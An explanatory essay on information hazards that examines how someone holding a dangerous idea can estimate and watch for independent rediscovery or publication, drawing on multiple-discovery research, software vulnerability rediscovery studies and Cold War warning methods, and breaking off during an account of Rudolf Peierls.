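# Watching whether others will develop or publish a known hazard, and acting on what is seen

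## A dangerous idea that others may also have

An information hazard is a risk from the actual or possible spread of true information that can cause harm or help someone cause it. Bostrom (2011) defined the term this way in *Information Hazards* and sorted such risks into types, with examples ranging from the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon to the ending of a film.

If a virologist or cryptographer finds something dangerous and keeps it secret, the secrecy works only while nobody else finds or publishes the idea. Someone who has seen a film faces the same problem with far less at stake. She can keep quiet about the ending, but her friends may still read it in a review. In this section, the "holder" is the person or group that has the idea and must decide what to do, and the "other party" is anyone who may develop or publish it independently. The holder has to ask whether there is another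 party and, if so, what to do.

Michael Aird, in a post for Convergence Analysis, a research group concerned with existential risk, points out that an idea can be an information hazard even if it never leads to harm. He prefers the term "potential information hazard" when nobody can yet give a specific reason to expect harm, and he thinks it unhelpful to apply that label to all biological research. Someone who holds a dangerous idea and wants to watch for others developing it therefore needs a particular idea to watch for, though it may contain little detail. Bostrom distinguishes data hazards, such as the genome of a lethal pathogen, from idea hazards, where the general idea is enough because a well-prepared developer can work out the details. Sometimes merely showing that something is possible makes it more likely that someone else will succeed, and they can do so without repeating all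 of the original holder's work.

### Potency and counterfactual rarity

Few hazards of this kind deserve a plan. In a second post for Convergence Analysis, published in 2020, Aird and Justin Shovelain proposed a quick test for identifying those that do. They meant it for information related to advanced technologies or catastrophic risks. The test consists of two questions, asked in order.

The first concerns potency, which is how large the effects of the information could be. Potency grows with the number of people the information may affect, how badly it would affect each of them, and how long the effects would last. Knowledge that a nuclear weapon is possible is highly potent, unlike knowledge of what somebody ate for breakfast, which has no potency. If potency is low, the holder can carry on without worrying.

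If the information's potency is high, the second question is how counterfactually rare it is, meaning how few people already have it or something close to it, or would soon reach it anyway. An idea tends to be rare if it takes specialised knowledge to reach, if it is counterintuitive, or if nobody has much reason to look for it. The idea that nuclear weapons are possible, for example, is potent but no longer rare.

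An idea's potency can often be judged from the idea itself, but its rarity depends on what strangers are doing, many of whom work quietly. An estimate of rarity is therefore partly a forecast, and it goes out of date. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) measure the hazard of a piece of biological information by how much capacity for harm it adds to what is already widely available. They note that this can change, for example when a technique the misuse depends on is about to become much cheaper.

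People who have a dangerous idea may also think it is rarer than it is. In a 2017 podcast, quoted in a reader's comment on the Convergence Analysis post, Andrew Critch recalled friends who felt sure around 2010 that nobody in government would recognise the importance of superintelligence within a decade. They had nearly convinced him when he saw Barack Obama discuss it in an interview. Critch advised anyone who has reached a dangerous conclusion to assume that somebody else may be about to reach it too. How often this happens is an empirical question that one anecdote can't answer, but the story illustrates a mistake that is easy to make about one's own ideas.

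### Two kinds of response

The rarity of the information determines what sort of action is worth taking. When information is both potent and rare, Aird and Shovelain recommend thinking harder about the hazard and considering information-related responses, which affect whether and how the information is developed or spread. For example, a scientist might avoid a line of research, or push for review of such research before anyone carries it out. When the information is potent but no longer rare, they suggest implementation-related responses, which make it harder to use for harm once people know it. Examples include controls on nuclear materials and norms against building nuclear weapons. Hiding the fact that a nuclear bomb can be built would achieve little now, because the main obstacle for most would-be builders is acting on that knowledge.

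As others become more likely to release a dangerous idea, its holder should shift effort from keeping silent to building defences. Suppose releasing the idea would do 100 units of harm, and others will release it anyway with probability *p*. The holder averts 100(1 − *p*) units by keeping silent. Suppose a silent holder can also build a defence that cuts the harm by three tenths. The defence matters only if others release the idea, so it averts a further 30*p* units. When *p* is 0.1, silence averts 90 units and the defence 3; when *p* is 0.9, silence averts 10 and the defence 27. This calculation leaves out time, which is a serious omission because silence that only delays the release by some years may still be worth a lot if somebody uses those years to prepare.

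Around 1974, an IBM team designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that became a US national standard in 1977. The team already knew of differential cryptanalysis, an attack that works back towards the key by comparing the encrypted forms of pairs of related messages. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir later discovered the method independently, and Gilmore (1990), in *Adi Shamir and Eli Biham reveal "Differential Cryptanalysis"*, reported its unveiling as the biggest news of the Crypto '90 conference that August. According to Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, Don Coppersmith, one of the DES designers, revealed only after this that his team had designed parts of the cipher to defeat the attack and had kept the method secret for 18 years for reasons of national security.

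So the team had combined secrecy with a defence, which was already in place when the secrecy failed. Coppersmith, in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, calculated that the published attack needed more than a million billion bytes of text chosen by the attacker. The case is favourable because the team was designing the cipher that needed protection, and could add the defence before anybody relied on it.

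In other cases, the two kinds of response can interfere with each other. In 2013 researchers reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not work against, and they withheld its genetic sequence. Lewis and colleagues observe that withholding the sequence also shut out most of the groups that could have worked on a countermeasure. When other laboratories later obtained the organism, their results contradicted the original claims about the antitoxins and about how different the sequence was. Secrecy had slowed the defence and, worse, the discovery that the danger was smaller than it looked.

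### Where monitoring stands

For information that passes both parts of the test, Aird and Shovelain list nine responses, ordered very approximately from least to most extreme. The first seven concern what the holder does with the information: share it, develop it without sharing it yet, think longer about the risks, word it so that it attracts less of the wrong attention, release part of it, tell a few chosen people, or leave it alone. The eighth is to monitor whether others may develop or share it. The ninth is to make others less likely to arrive at it at all, for instance by destroying one's notes and no longer recommending the works that led to the idea. Aird and Shovelain also list two responses that they could not confidently place in the ranking: developing countermeasures, and improving the values or abilities of the groups that might come to hold the information.

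The authors use "monitoring" to mean actively investigating whether anyone is developing or sharing the information, or seems likely to. The holder may do this after dropping the idea or while cautiously continuing with it. If the holder finds such a case, they might warn the people concerned about the risks, tell the relevant authorities, or try to make the information harder to act on. These responses differ in who decides whether the work goes ahead. A warning leaves the decision with the people doing the work, a report may leave it with the authorities, and making the information harder to act on doesn't require anyone to agree to stop. In the authors' only worked example, an AI safety researcher who has come to think a line of research is very unsafe checks published papers and asks around "in very vague and careful ways". The researcher finds a group working on something similar and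 contacts it to explain why the research may be too risky to pursue.

Monitoring may not belong near the extreme end of the list. Searching published papers may take an afternoon, whereas abandoning a line of research, which is ranked as milder, may mean losing years of work. Some looking also has to come first, because nobody can tell how rare an idea is without knowing something about what other people are doing. The high ranking makes more sense for asking around, since questions can draw attention to the idea that the holder wants to keep obscure.

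Aird and Shovelain do not say what would count as a sign of another party, how often to look, or how far a fruitless search should reassure anyone. They also do not give a rule for choosing among the responses, which they list as one of two things left for future work. They say they wrote both the test and the list for individuals who want to reduce the hazards of their own actions. Monitoring is concerned with hazards that other people might cause, and they say the ideas would need some modifications before anyone applied them to such hazards.

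Later work has filled part of the gap. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper from RAND's Meselson Center, which works on biological threats, has not been peer reviewed. It criticises the existing literature for not prescribing a solution and sets out a procedure. A research team answers 26 questions, split between the proposal stage and the early part of the project, and goes through them again at the end. Scores from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for consequence then place the project in a risk group, which carries a recommendation. For example, a project with a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2 should publish its results without the methods or the sensitive data. The procedure gives an organisation a rule for deciding about its own results, but it was not designed for a holder who hears that strangers are about to publish the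 same thing.

### Developing is one event and publishing another

Aird and Shovelain usually write of "developing and/or sharing" information, where developing means coming up with it or discovering it independently through research. People often do one without the other. IBM's team developed differential cryptanalysis and kept it to themselves for 18 years. People also share information they did not develop. For example, someone who reads about a technology in academic journals may warn national security officials who would not have read those journals, making it more likely that a state turns the technology into a weapon. Aird and Shovelain expect many more people to be in a position to do harm by sharing information than by discovering it.

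The difference between developing a hazard and publishing it matters to someone who already holds the idea, because the signs differ. Development shows, if at all, in a group's research, purchases and hiring, while plans to publish show in talks, drafts and submissions. A developer who means harm has no reason to publish, so a holder who watches only the literature will miss the most dangerous developers.

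The possible responses also depend on how far the other group has got. A group still doing the work may be willing to change course, and one that has finished can still agree not to share its results. Editors, funders or governments can step in during a short period before publication. After publication, nobody can take the information back, so responses aimed at controlling it can do little.

A dispute over influenza research shows how late that short period comes. In September 2011, as Lewis and colleagues recount, the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made H5N1 avian influenza contagious in a mammal model. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group had reached the same general conclusion through a different type of experiment. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, reviewed both manuscripts and recommended against publishing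 them. By then two laboratories had the result, and a conference audience had heard about Fouchier's. The board could still influence how much detail was published, but not whether anyone developed the information. Lewis and colleagues add that a public quarrel at this stage draws attention to the disputed information, and they would prefer such decisions to be made before the research begins.

### Counterfactual possession

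How rare an idea is also depends on whom one counts. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examined whether publishing AI research does more to help misuse or to prevent it. One factor they weigh is counterfactual possession, which occurs when a would-be attacker acquires the knowledge even without the publication. They write that the attacker could discover it independently, get it from other attackers, or read it in somebody else's publication.

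OpenAI's handling of its GPT-2 language models is an example of the last route. In February 2019 the company chose not to release the weights of its larger models immediately, because it was concerned that people would mass-produce plausible false text. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to show that replication was straightforward. The release mattered more than the demonstration to anyone who could use such a model but not build one.

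Aird and Shovelain, who read the paper only after writing their post, call the two concepts "somewhat similar". High possession corresponds to low rarity, but the concepts also differ in whom they consider. Counterfactual rarity counts everyone who has the information or soon will. Shevlane and Dafoe consider attackers and defenders separately, and they warn against judging the attackers by the most capable among them. They also argue that researchers deciding whether to publish should disregard the third route, publication by someone else, because each should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. A holder who has already decided to stay silent is in a different situation and needs to prepare for someone else to publish.

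A holder who learns that two leading laboratories have the same dangerous idea knows that it is no longer rare among experts, but may still have good reason to keep it from everybody else. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps attackers who could apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it, a group they describe as being in the "Goldilocks zone". Lewis and colleagues argue similarly about biology. If the likely misusers are few and sophisticated, they probably already have any idea that is easy to find, so sharing it adds little risk. But when there are many unskilled misusers, publicising even an easily found idea can give it to people who mostly would never have found it themselves.

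## How often someone else finds the same thing

Before looking for any sign of another party, a holder needs a starting estimate of how likely a second discovery is. Sociologists have collected hundreds of cases in which scientists independently found the same thing. This shows that repeat discovery is common, but these cases are little help in estimating how soon the second discovery follows the first. There is better evidence on timing in software security, because companies keep dated records of who reported which flaw.

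### Multiple discovery in science

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. One was the theory of natural selection. Charles Darwin had been working on it for about twenty years without publishing it when Alfred Russel Wallace sent him an essay in 1858 containing much the same idea. Ogburn and Thomas argued that inventions become more or less inevitable once a culture has the knowledge they depend on. A holder can't use their list to estimate how likely a second discovery is, because it leaves out everything that only one person found.

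In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that discoveries with only one known discoverer are the ones that need explaining. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. Merton thought that many single discoveries would have become multiple ones if the first publication had not stopped other people's work. Scientists often abandon a project when they read that somebody else has finished it, and they hurry to publish because they expect others to publish first. He also pointed to Henry Cavendish, who left many results unpublished that others later found for themselves. Cavendish's case is the closest to that of someone who keeps a known hazard secret, since silence gives nobody else a reason to stop. But Merton's argument is hard to test, because a defender can always explain a single discovery by supposing that unknown rivals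 gave up.

In 1979 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton published a way to estimate what the lists leave out. He assumed that many people make many attempts at discovery, each with a small probability of success. The number of times people discover a given idea then follows a Poisson distribution, and the share of ideas found exactly *k* times is e^(−μ)μ^k/*k*!, where μ is the average number of discoveries per idea. Since the same formula covers ideas found once and ideas never found, the multiples alone are enough to estimate both.

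Simonton's collection of 579 multiples had 449 with two discoverers and 104 with three. In a Poisson distribution with mean μ, the ratio of triples to doubles is μ/3, so these counts give a mean of about 0.7 discoverers per idea. Half of all ideas would then have no discoverer, about 35% would have one, and about 16% would have more than one. Among ideas that anyone finds, roughly 31% would have a second finder. Merton's counts give about 37% by the same method.

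This figure of about a third gives a holder only limited guidance. It depends on the assumptions that all ideas are equally easy to find and that historians notice triples as readily as doubles. It also doesn't indicate how soon a second discovery would come. In about a fifth of Merton's cases the discoveries came within a year of each other, but in about a third they were ten years or more apart.

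In *Scooped!*, the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein measured what happens when two teams work toward the same result at the same time. Structural biologists work out the shapes of proteins and deposit them in the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps an entry confidential until the team publishes. Hill and Stein looked for proteins that different teams had deposited before the first team's entry became public, so neither could have copied the other's deposit. The teams that lost these races were only 2.5% less likely to publish, but they were 18% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, and their papers received 20% fewer citations. These figures cover only cases where a rival existed, so they can't show how often one does. They suggest that a team close to finishing will usually publish even after another team publishes first, which counts against Merton's picture of rivals who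 quietly give up.

### Counting rediscovery in software

Two people who report the same faulty piece of code have plainly found the same thing, while two scientists may disagree about whether their discoveries match. Security researchers have therefore been able to count second discoveries, but the two main studies produced quite different results.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied a private stockpile of exploits, meaning code that uses a flaw to gain access to a system or control over it. RAND had obtained the data from a group, called BUSBY in the study, that finds flaws and writes exploits for them. The data covered more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016, all built on flaws that had no public fix when BUSBY found them. BUSBY's situation was close to a holder's, since it knew about the flaws and mostly kept them to itself.

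The researchers imagined an organisation that checks its stockpile at regular intervals and throws out every exploit whose flaw outsiders have disclosed. The median share lost was 0.87% with a check every 90 days, 5.76% with a check once a year, and about 40% over the whole 14 years. A rediscovery rate quoted without its time interval can therefore make the risk look large or small.

The same data also support a higher estimate. For 127 exploits with usable dates, Ablon and Bogart calculated an average life of 6.9 years, assuming a constant risk of disclosure. That average implies that about 13% of exploits die in a year, more than twice the headline figure. Part of the gap probably arises because the headline figure is a median, which a few years with high rates hardly affect, and the yearly rates varied a lot (the standard deviation was 6.79 percentage points). A quarter of the exploits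 had also died within about 18 months, sooner than expected under a constant risk.

Both estimates miss some discoveries, because the study could record a second finder only if that finder disclosed the flaw. Ablon and Bogart accept that others may have known about some exploits they counted as alive, and they could not measure how much two secret stockpiles overlap. They think that overlap might be higher than the one they found if secretive groups look for similar flaws with similar methods, or lower if each group stops looking once it has a few flaws in a given target.

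Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted duplicate reports instead. They collected 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, that had been reported to four software projects. A second party had also reported 340 of them, or 12.7%, before the fix became public. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for the Android operating system. It was only 3.5% for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, but that project's records were poor. For example, two groups found its best-known flaw, Heartbleed, within days of each other in 2014 after it had been in the code for years, but the records credit only one of them.

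Most of these second discoveries came quickly. Among Chrome flaws, 6.9% had a duplicate within a month and 9.5% within three months; for Android the figures were 13.9% and 20.2%. Both three-month figures are more than ten times RAND's.

Readers may also see higher numbers from the same group. The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* reported rates of 15% to 20% within a year, from the first version of the paper in July 2017. Soon afterwards, Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged in *What You See Is What You Get* that the Chrome data had mistakenly included both duplicates that Google's automatic testing system had generated and repeated reports from the same person. The figures above come from the corrected version of October 2017.

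### Why the two estimates differ

The samples contain different flaws. BUSBY's researchers kept flaws that they could turn into working exploits, and about 60% of them affected software whose code is not public, mostly Microsoft products. Herr and colleagues studied open-source software and included any severe flaw that somebody had reported, whether or not an attacker could easily use it. Companies pay rewards for such reports, so many people search the same popular programs. More people probably find the easier flaws, too. The security company Bugcrowd told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most severe flaws had duplicates, compared with 28.1% in the next tier.

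The studies also measured different things. RAND measured how often the public found flaws that one skilled and secretive group already knew about, while Herr and colleagues measured how often any two parties reported the same flaw to its maker. Herr and colleagues expect their figures to be too low because their records stop when the fix appears. Hardly anyone reports a flaw that the maker has already repaired, so later discoveries go uncounted. This may also explain some of the concentration of duplicate reports in the first month, since a flaw fixed after five weeks is unlikely to be reported again in the sixth.

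Neither figure is the true rate for software in general. A holder who used unusual skill to find a flaw where few people search resembles BUSBY and can start near the RAND figures. Someone who found a flaw in a popular program while many others were hunting for rewards should start with the higher ones. Ablon and Bogart found little else to guide the choice. The type of flaw, the platform and whether the code was public made no statistically significant difference to how long an exploit lasted, although their sample was small. A former manager of exploit developers suggested to them that the best sign an exploit would last was that other researchers had already searched thoroughly for flaws of the same kind and missed this one.

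### Reports from 2026

Both studies predate the use of large language models to search for flaws. In spring 2026, maintainers of widely used software described what had changed since then, in a public security mailing list discussion titled *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. Lang (2026), who works on encryption at the software company Red Hat, wrote that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaw within the embargo, the period when those who know of a flaw agree to keep it private. Greg KH (2026) wrote that different groups were sending duplicate reports of Linux kernel flaws in the few days it took to merge a fix. Three weeks later, Bagnall (2026) estimated that "maybe a third" of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, were being reported more than once.

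These are maintainers' impressions. None of the three messages gives a count of reports, and maintainers may remember duplicates better than reports that arrived only once. Still, the three worked on different software and described the same pattern. Bagnall added that the invalid reports all seemed to be wrong in different ways, which suggests that the duplicates do not simply come from a model making the same mistake for everyone.

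Public records also point to more searching. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, found that the main public catalogue of software flaws credited 10,326 different finders between January and October 2026, about 2.6 times as many as a year earlier. If the RAND rate rose in proportion, it would go from 5.7% a year to about 14%. This adjustment is crude because the new finders may be searching different software and may have better tools than the old ones.

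The preprint also suggests that newer tools may find flaws that people and older tools have missed for a decade. In mid to late 2026, finders reported 6 to 11 times as many severe flaws a month that were at least ten years old as they did in 2025, counting only flaws whose faulty code could be dated.

### From a rate to a probability

To compare these figures, a holder has to convert them to the same period. Suppose that a second discovery is equally likely at every moment and happens at a rate of λ per year. The chance that nobody has made it after *t* years is exp(−λ*t*), so the probability of a second discovery by then is

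P = 1 − exp(−λ*t*).

A yearly probability of 5.7% means that exp(−λ) is 0.943, so λ is about 0.059. Ninety days is about 0.247 of a year, so the probability over 90 days is 1 − exp(−0.059 × 0.247), or about 1.4%, compared with the 0.87% that RAND reported for the same period. RAND's sample was small, and several of its 90-day windows contained no disclosures, which pulled the median down.

Suppose instead that a third of flaws had a second finder within 90 days. The chance of a flaw escaping rediscovery for one such period would be two thirds. A year contains about 4.06 periods, so the chance of escaping for the whole year would be (2/3)^4.06, or about 19%, and the yearly probability of rediscovery would be about 81%. This is only an illustration, because Bagnall's message gives no time window. The yearly figure would be 33% if the duplicates of Samba's flaws arrived over a full year, and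 over 99% if they arrived within 30 days.

| Starting assumption | 90 days | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year (Ablon and Bogart, yearly median) | 1.4% | 5.7% | 25% |
| Average life of 6.9 years (Ablon and Bogart, survival model) | 3.5% | 13% | 52% |
| One third in 90 days (illustration) | 33% | 81% | over 99% |

Even a small yearly chance of rediscovery adds up. At the RAND rate of 5.7% a year, a secret has about a 39% chance of lasting 16 years, which is roughly how long IBM's team knew of differential cryptanalysis before outsiders published it. If that rate is roughly right for cryptography, the secret didn't need extraordinary luck to last that long, but nobody has measured the rate for cryptography.

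The formula becomes less reliable the further it is extended beyond the period the data cover. In the Chrome records, 6.9% of flaws had a duplicate after one month. At a constant rate, this would have risen to about 19% after three months, but it rose to only 9.5%. Some of the shortfall may come from fixes that ended the count. Flaws also differ in difficulty, so people find the easy ones early and the rest more slowly. Turning a one-month figure into a yearly one can therefore greatly exaggerate the risk, and the 81% above may be too high for the same reason.

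### When everyone searches with the same tools

The formula also requires an estimate of λ, and the obvious way to get one is to add up the searchers' individual rates of discovery. If *n* other people are searching independently and each finds the flaw at rate *r*, then λ is *nr*. Suppose ten others are searching and each has a 3% chance of finding a particular flaw this quarter. The chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26%.

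Now suppose that all ten run the same tool on the same code and always get the same result. The tool finds 3% of flaws, so the chance that anyone finds a randomly chosen flaw is only 3%, because the other nine searches add nothing. But if the holder found a flaw with that same tool, the chance that the ten will find it too is close to 100%. Assuming independence gives 26% in both cases, which is far too high for a random flaw and far too low for the holder's flaw.

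Language models do not always give the same answer, so the real figure lies between these extremes. In the passage Lang was replying to, Jacob Bachmeyer took the pessimistic view that any flaw found with a language model should be treated as "already publicly known", since another person who asks a similar question will get a similar result. A holder could test this by running the model several more times, each from a fresh start, and counting how often it returns the same finding. If it did so in three runs out of ten, and 20 other people each ran it once in the same way, the chance that at least one of them found the flaw would be over 99%. This is an upper estimate, because people will point their tools at different code and ask different questions.

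Shared tools caused the same problem before language models. Many researchers use fuzzers, programs that feed junk data into software until it crashes, and Herr and colleagues counted it as rediscovery when Google's fuzzer and an outsider found the same flaw. They reasoned that if a tool is widely available, people who mean harm are more likely to have it too. Ablon and Bogart note that even a deeply buried flaw can have several finders if researchers share a technique. The difficulty of finding a flaw therefore helps keep it secret only if other people would also find the search difficult.

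Duplicate discoveries in the Chrome data are more concentrated than independent chance would predict. If each flaw had the same small probability of attracting duplicates, about 6% of the flaws with at least one duplicate would have had two or more. The actual share was about 20%. This pattern could arise because some flaws are easier to find, because researchers share tools, or because they follow each other's work. Herr and colleagues mention two well-known researchers whose disclosures had made it obvious that a particular Microsoft program was worth searching. Vulnerability researchers told Ablon and Bogart that many others tend to search code in which somebody has just disclosed a flaw. The chance of rediscovery can therefore jump after a disclosure, even if nobody else has yet found the holder's flaw.

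How the holder got the idea is therefore a better guide to the starting probability of rediscovery than how clever the idea seems. For a flaw that took rare expertise and an unusual method to find, a starting estimate of 6% to 13% a year is defensible. If many people are searching the same program, 10% to 20% within three months fits the older data better. If an ordinary request to a public model produced the flaw, the holder should plan for a second finder within weeks, though the evidence for this is still thin. Nobody has counted rediscovery comparably outside software, so a biologist or physicist who borrows these rates should use a wide range and lean towards the top of it if the idea came from a method that has just become easy to use.

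## Signs that others are developing or about to publish it

Rates of rediscovery give a holder a starting point, but they describe flaws and discoveries in general. To find out whether anyone is working on this particular idea, the holder has to look at what other people are doing. It helps to decide beforehand what to look for, because almost any busy laboratory will seem suspicious to someone who is already worried.

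Intelligence analysts faced a similar problem during the Cold War, when they had to judge from fragmentary evidence whether another state was preparing to attack. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002) explains how they did this. Cynthia Grabo specialised in this kind of warning for the US government from 1949 to 1980, and originally wrote the book in the early 1970s as a classified textbook. She wrote about armies, so her method applies to research only by analogy. Armies try to hide a planned surprise attack, while most researchers want people to know about their work. A holder will therefore usually see more than her analysts did, though much of it will be irrelevant.

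### Listing the steps in advance

Grabo uses "indicator" for a step that the adversary would have to take, or might take, before attacking, and "indication" for information that the step is happening. The CIA's *Study in Indications Methodology* describes a working list of 123 indicators for the Soviet Union, China and their allies. One indicator was active reconnaissance by aircraft, submarines or ships, and it became an indication when a Soviet Tu-95 flew over an American aircraft carrier.

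Analysts based these lists on what any country must do before a war, what they knew of this country's military doctrine, and what it had done in recent crises. A holder can similarly list the steps that the work requires and those that are customary in the field, and can also draw on their own experience of reaching the idea. That experience can mislead, because somebody else may reach the idea in a different way. The two groups that made H5N1 influenza contagious in mammals used different types of experiment, so a list based on one group's methods might have missed the other group.

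For each step, the holder should write down what visible signs it would leave and what else could explain them. Suppose a cryptographer has found an attack on a widely used cipher. Another group would probably try its own attack on a weakened version first, and it might publish the result. Biham and Shamir, using differential cryptanalysis, published attacks in 1990 on versions of DES with up to 15 of its 16 rounds of scrambling, and their attack on the full cipher followed in 1992. But cryptographers often attack weakened ciphers, and most of these attacks are never extended to the full version. The cryptographer would learn more from seeing a group move from 8 rounds to 12 and then to 15 than from seeing a single attack on a weakened version.

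Grabo advises analysts to weigh a sign by how rarely it has occurred in peacetime, including in crises that ended without a war. Countries move troops for exercises every year, but they hardly ever mobilise the whole nation unless they expect to fight. In research, buying a fast computer is a weak sign, like a troop exercise. Few signs are as strong as full mobilisation, although hiring the only three specialists in an obscure technique may come close.

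The holder should expect to see only a few of the items on the list. Grabo warns that even a major mobilisation involves a small fraction of a full indicator list, and that intelligence services observe a smaller fraction still. She would keep an indicator even if nobody is likely to detect it, since somebody may come across it by luck. She also insists that ticking off items has never produced a warning by itself.

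The tool Grabo valued most was a chronology, in which the analyst enters each odd event under the date it happened, not the date the news arrived. Suppose a holder learns in March that a researcher left her university the previous June, and in May that a company leased a laboratory that same June. The two events may seem unrelated when the news arrives two months apart, but the chronology puts them in the same month, which is a reason to look at them again. They may still be unrelated, and critics complained that chronologies made coincidences look like connections. Grabo accepted that this could happen, but she thought that analysts looking back on a crisis nearly always found that more of the information had been relevant than most people had realised.

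### How early each sign appears

A sign is only useful if it leaves time to act. In slides on how companies can anticipate events, Jablonski (2019) rates indicators partly by timeliness, from 1 to 5. A 1 means the information becomes available less than a week before the event or during it. Indicators rated 4 or 5 are usually the most valuable, because they leave time to respond.

Nobody seems to have measured how much warning the common signs of research give. The times below are rough estimates based on how grants, patents and journals normally work, so a holder should use figures from their own field instead where possible.

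| Sign of development | Usual lead time before a result | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring for an unusual mix of skills | One to three years | Staff leave, and groups grow for other reasons |
| A grant for work on the problem | Two to five years | Applicants describe their aims broadly and often change course |
| Purchases of special equipment or computing time | Several months to two years | Most equipment serves several projects |
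| A published patent application | Often none, since the inventor has usually finished the main idea | Companies patent many ideas that they never use |
| A researcher who changes subject or falls silent | Months to years | Illness, teaching, a new job or ordinary commercial secrecy |

| Sign of coming publication | Usual lead time before the details are public | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
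| A title in a conference programme | Weeks to months | The talk may repeat old results or leave out the method |
| A submission to a journal | Several months, though usually only editors and reviewers know of it | The journal may reject the paper |
| A preprint | None if it contains the details, though the journal version may be months away | The result may be wrong |
| A change to public code | Hours to weeks before an announcement | Programmers make routine repairs every day |

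Patents come late because most patent offices publish an application about 18 months after the inventor files it. Some don't appear in time to be useful. Leo Szilard, for example, assigned his 1930s patent on the idea of a nuclear chain reaction to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Code changes pose a different problem, because programmers who repair a flaw in open-source software have to publish the repair, and a skilled reader can sometimes work back from it to the flaw. By the time a holder notices such a change, an attacker may have noticed it too.

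A conference talk can leave more time to act before the paper appears. *Science* printed Ron Fouchier's full influenza paper in June 2012, nine months after his talk in Malta, though the dispute over whether to publish made this gap unusually long.

The earliest signs are usually the hardest to interpret. A grant may come years before any result, but the group could still use the money for something harmless. A preprint shows exactly what the group has found, but by then the holder can no longer keep it from becoming public. It is sensible to use early signs to decide whom to watch more closely and to save drastic responses for later signs.

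These lead times can't be used to predict a date. US analysts once sorted their indicators into long-range, intermediate and short-range groups, but they mostly gave this up after finding that it could mislead them. Grabo recounts that in May 1968 the Soviet Union mobilised some units and sent them to the Czechoslovak border, where they waited more than three months before invading. In Hungary in 1956, Soviet forces had made all their preparations in a few days. She adds that signs can become scarcer just before an attack, when the preparations are complete. Something similar probably happens in research, since a group that is writing up its results has stopped hiring and buying equipment. A quiet month after several busy ones should therefore not reassure the holder much.

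### Flyorov and the missing papers

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov was a lieutenant in the Red Army. Two years earlier he and Konstantin Petrzhak had reported spontaneous fission, in which a uranium nucleus splits without anything striking it. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short popular account of his life, he came across some recent foreign journals and noticed that they no longer carried articles on nuclear topics. He inferred that Western scientists were working on nuclear weapons in secret. He then wrote to Stalin, recommending that the Soviet Union resume its own research and start making an atomic bomb.

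The Soviets also seem to have treated the lack of any American response to the 1940 discovery as evidence. Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, quotes a claim that this silence helped to convince them that the Americans were developing a bomb. He also suggests that American physicists had another good reason not to reply, because the Soviet Union had signed a non-aggression pact with Nazi Germany in August 1939.

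The disappearance of a whole subject is much stronger evidence than one unanswered paper. Physicists published about a hundred papers on fission in 1939. If papers had continued to appear at random at that rate, there would have been an average of 25 every three months, and the chance of seeing none in three months would have been e^−25, or practically zero. A researcher who averages two papers a year has a 37% chance (e^−1) of publishing nothing in any given six months.

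This calculation only rules out luck. The war had taken many physicists away from their usual work, for example to develop radar, and that would have reduced the number of papers published even without a bomb project. Flyorov's inference would have been stronger if he had checked that papers in other branches of physics were still appearing as usual.

Flyorov was right, but he could not reliably have judged from the silence how far the Americans had got. It began with a campaign by physicists in 1939 and 1940 to keep fission results from Germany. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official history of the bomb project, describes a censorship committee that the physicist Gregory Breit proposed in April 1940, mainly to control papers on uranium fission. The US Army did not take over the bomb work until the summer of 1942. Someone who drew Flyorov's conclusion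 in 1940 would have imagined a much larger programme than existed. The silence then showed that American physicists thought a bomb might be possible and feared that others would build it.

It is also hard to know how much his letter achieved. The army recalled Flyorov from the front in 1943. By then, according to Scientific Russia, intelligence had confirmed that the West had a nuclear project. According to an archive's summary of a letter by Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet project, Stalin decided to start a small weapons programme in late 1942 or early 1943 because his own scientists were pressing him and he had intelligence reports about the secret British and American work. Flyorov was one of those scientists, but the reports might have been enough to persuade Stalin without him.

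Even so, the case shows that withholding publication can alert the people it is meant to keep uninformed. A researcher who has never mentioned an idea reveals nothing by staying quiet about it, but silence is noticeable in a field that has been publishing every week, especially if its best-known researchers all stop at once. This does not mean that the American physicists should have kept publishing. Flyorov could work out from their silence that they took the bomb seriously, but he got none of the measurements in the papers they held back. The secrecy did, however, give a rival a reason to start making those measurements himself.

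### Peierls and the lecture lists

Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist in Britain, was trying to find out whether Germany had a bomb project. He had the hazardous knowledge himself, because he and Otto Frisch had written the first technical account of a practical atomic weapon in March 1940. He later described his search in a recording from the archives of the American Institute of Physics, *Rudolf Peierls talks about working with intelligence officers*.

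Intelligence officers asked Peierls, through an intermediary, how they could find out what the Germans were doing. He suggested checking whether the physicists who would probably be involved were away from their universities or had many visitors, and he put Werner Heisenberg at the top of his list. The officers found this peculiar, because Heisenberg had lectured in Cambridge in 1939 and they had no record of his leaving the country. Peierls was horrified. He thought the service improved later under a very good man, but he decided to do some intelligence work of his own from publications.

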